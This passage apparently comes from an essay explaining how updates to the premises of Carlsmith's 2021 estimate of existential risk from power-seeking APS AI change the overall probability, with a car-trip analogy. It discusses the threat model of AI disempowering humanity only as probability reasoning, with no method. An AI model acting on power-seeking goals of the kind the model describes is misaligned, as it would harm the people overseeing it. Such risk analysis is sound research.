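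In Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, confirming the first premise, that advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) AI becomes feasible by 2070, raises the total risk estimate from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. If developers are also spending heavily to build and sell APS systems, the second premise is practically settled too, and the total reaches about 10 percent. Someone whose estimate jumps to 50 percent must have changed their mind about the other four premises or think the early arrival of APS systems makes those premises much more likely.

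The effect on the total risk estimate depends on why a reader raises the probability of the first premise. If AI has progressed faster than they expected, the total should usually rise. But a reader might go from 65 to 100 percent only because they decide that the definition of an APS system is easier to meet than they had thought. The danger hasn't changed in that case, so the later probabilities should fall and the total should stay about the same.

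Even if APS systems already exist, the later premises cover every APS system that people deploy before 2070, including far more capable successors to the systems of 2026. Carlsmith compared one possible course of the risk to a planned car trip. The chance of an accident that day rises once the trip is certain to go ahead, then falls during the drive as less of the road remains.
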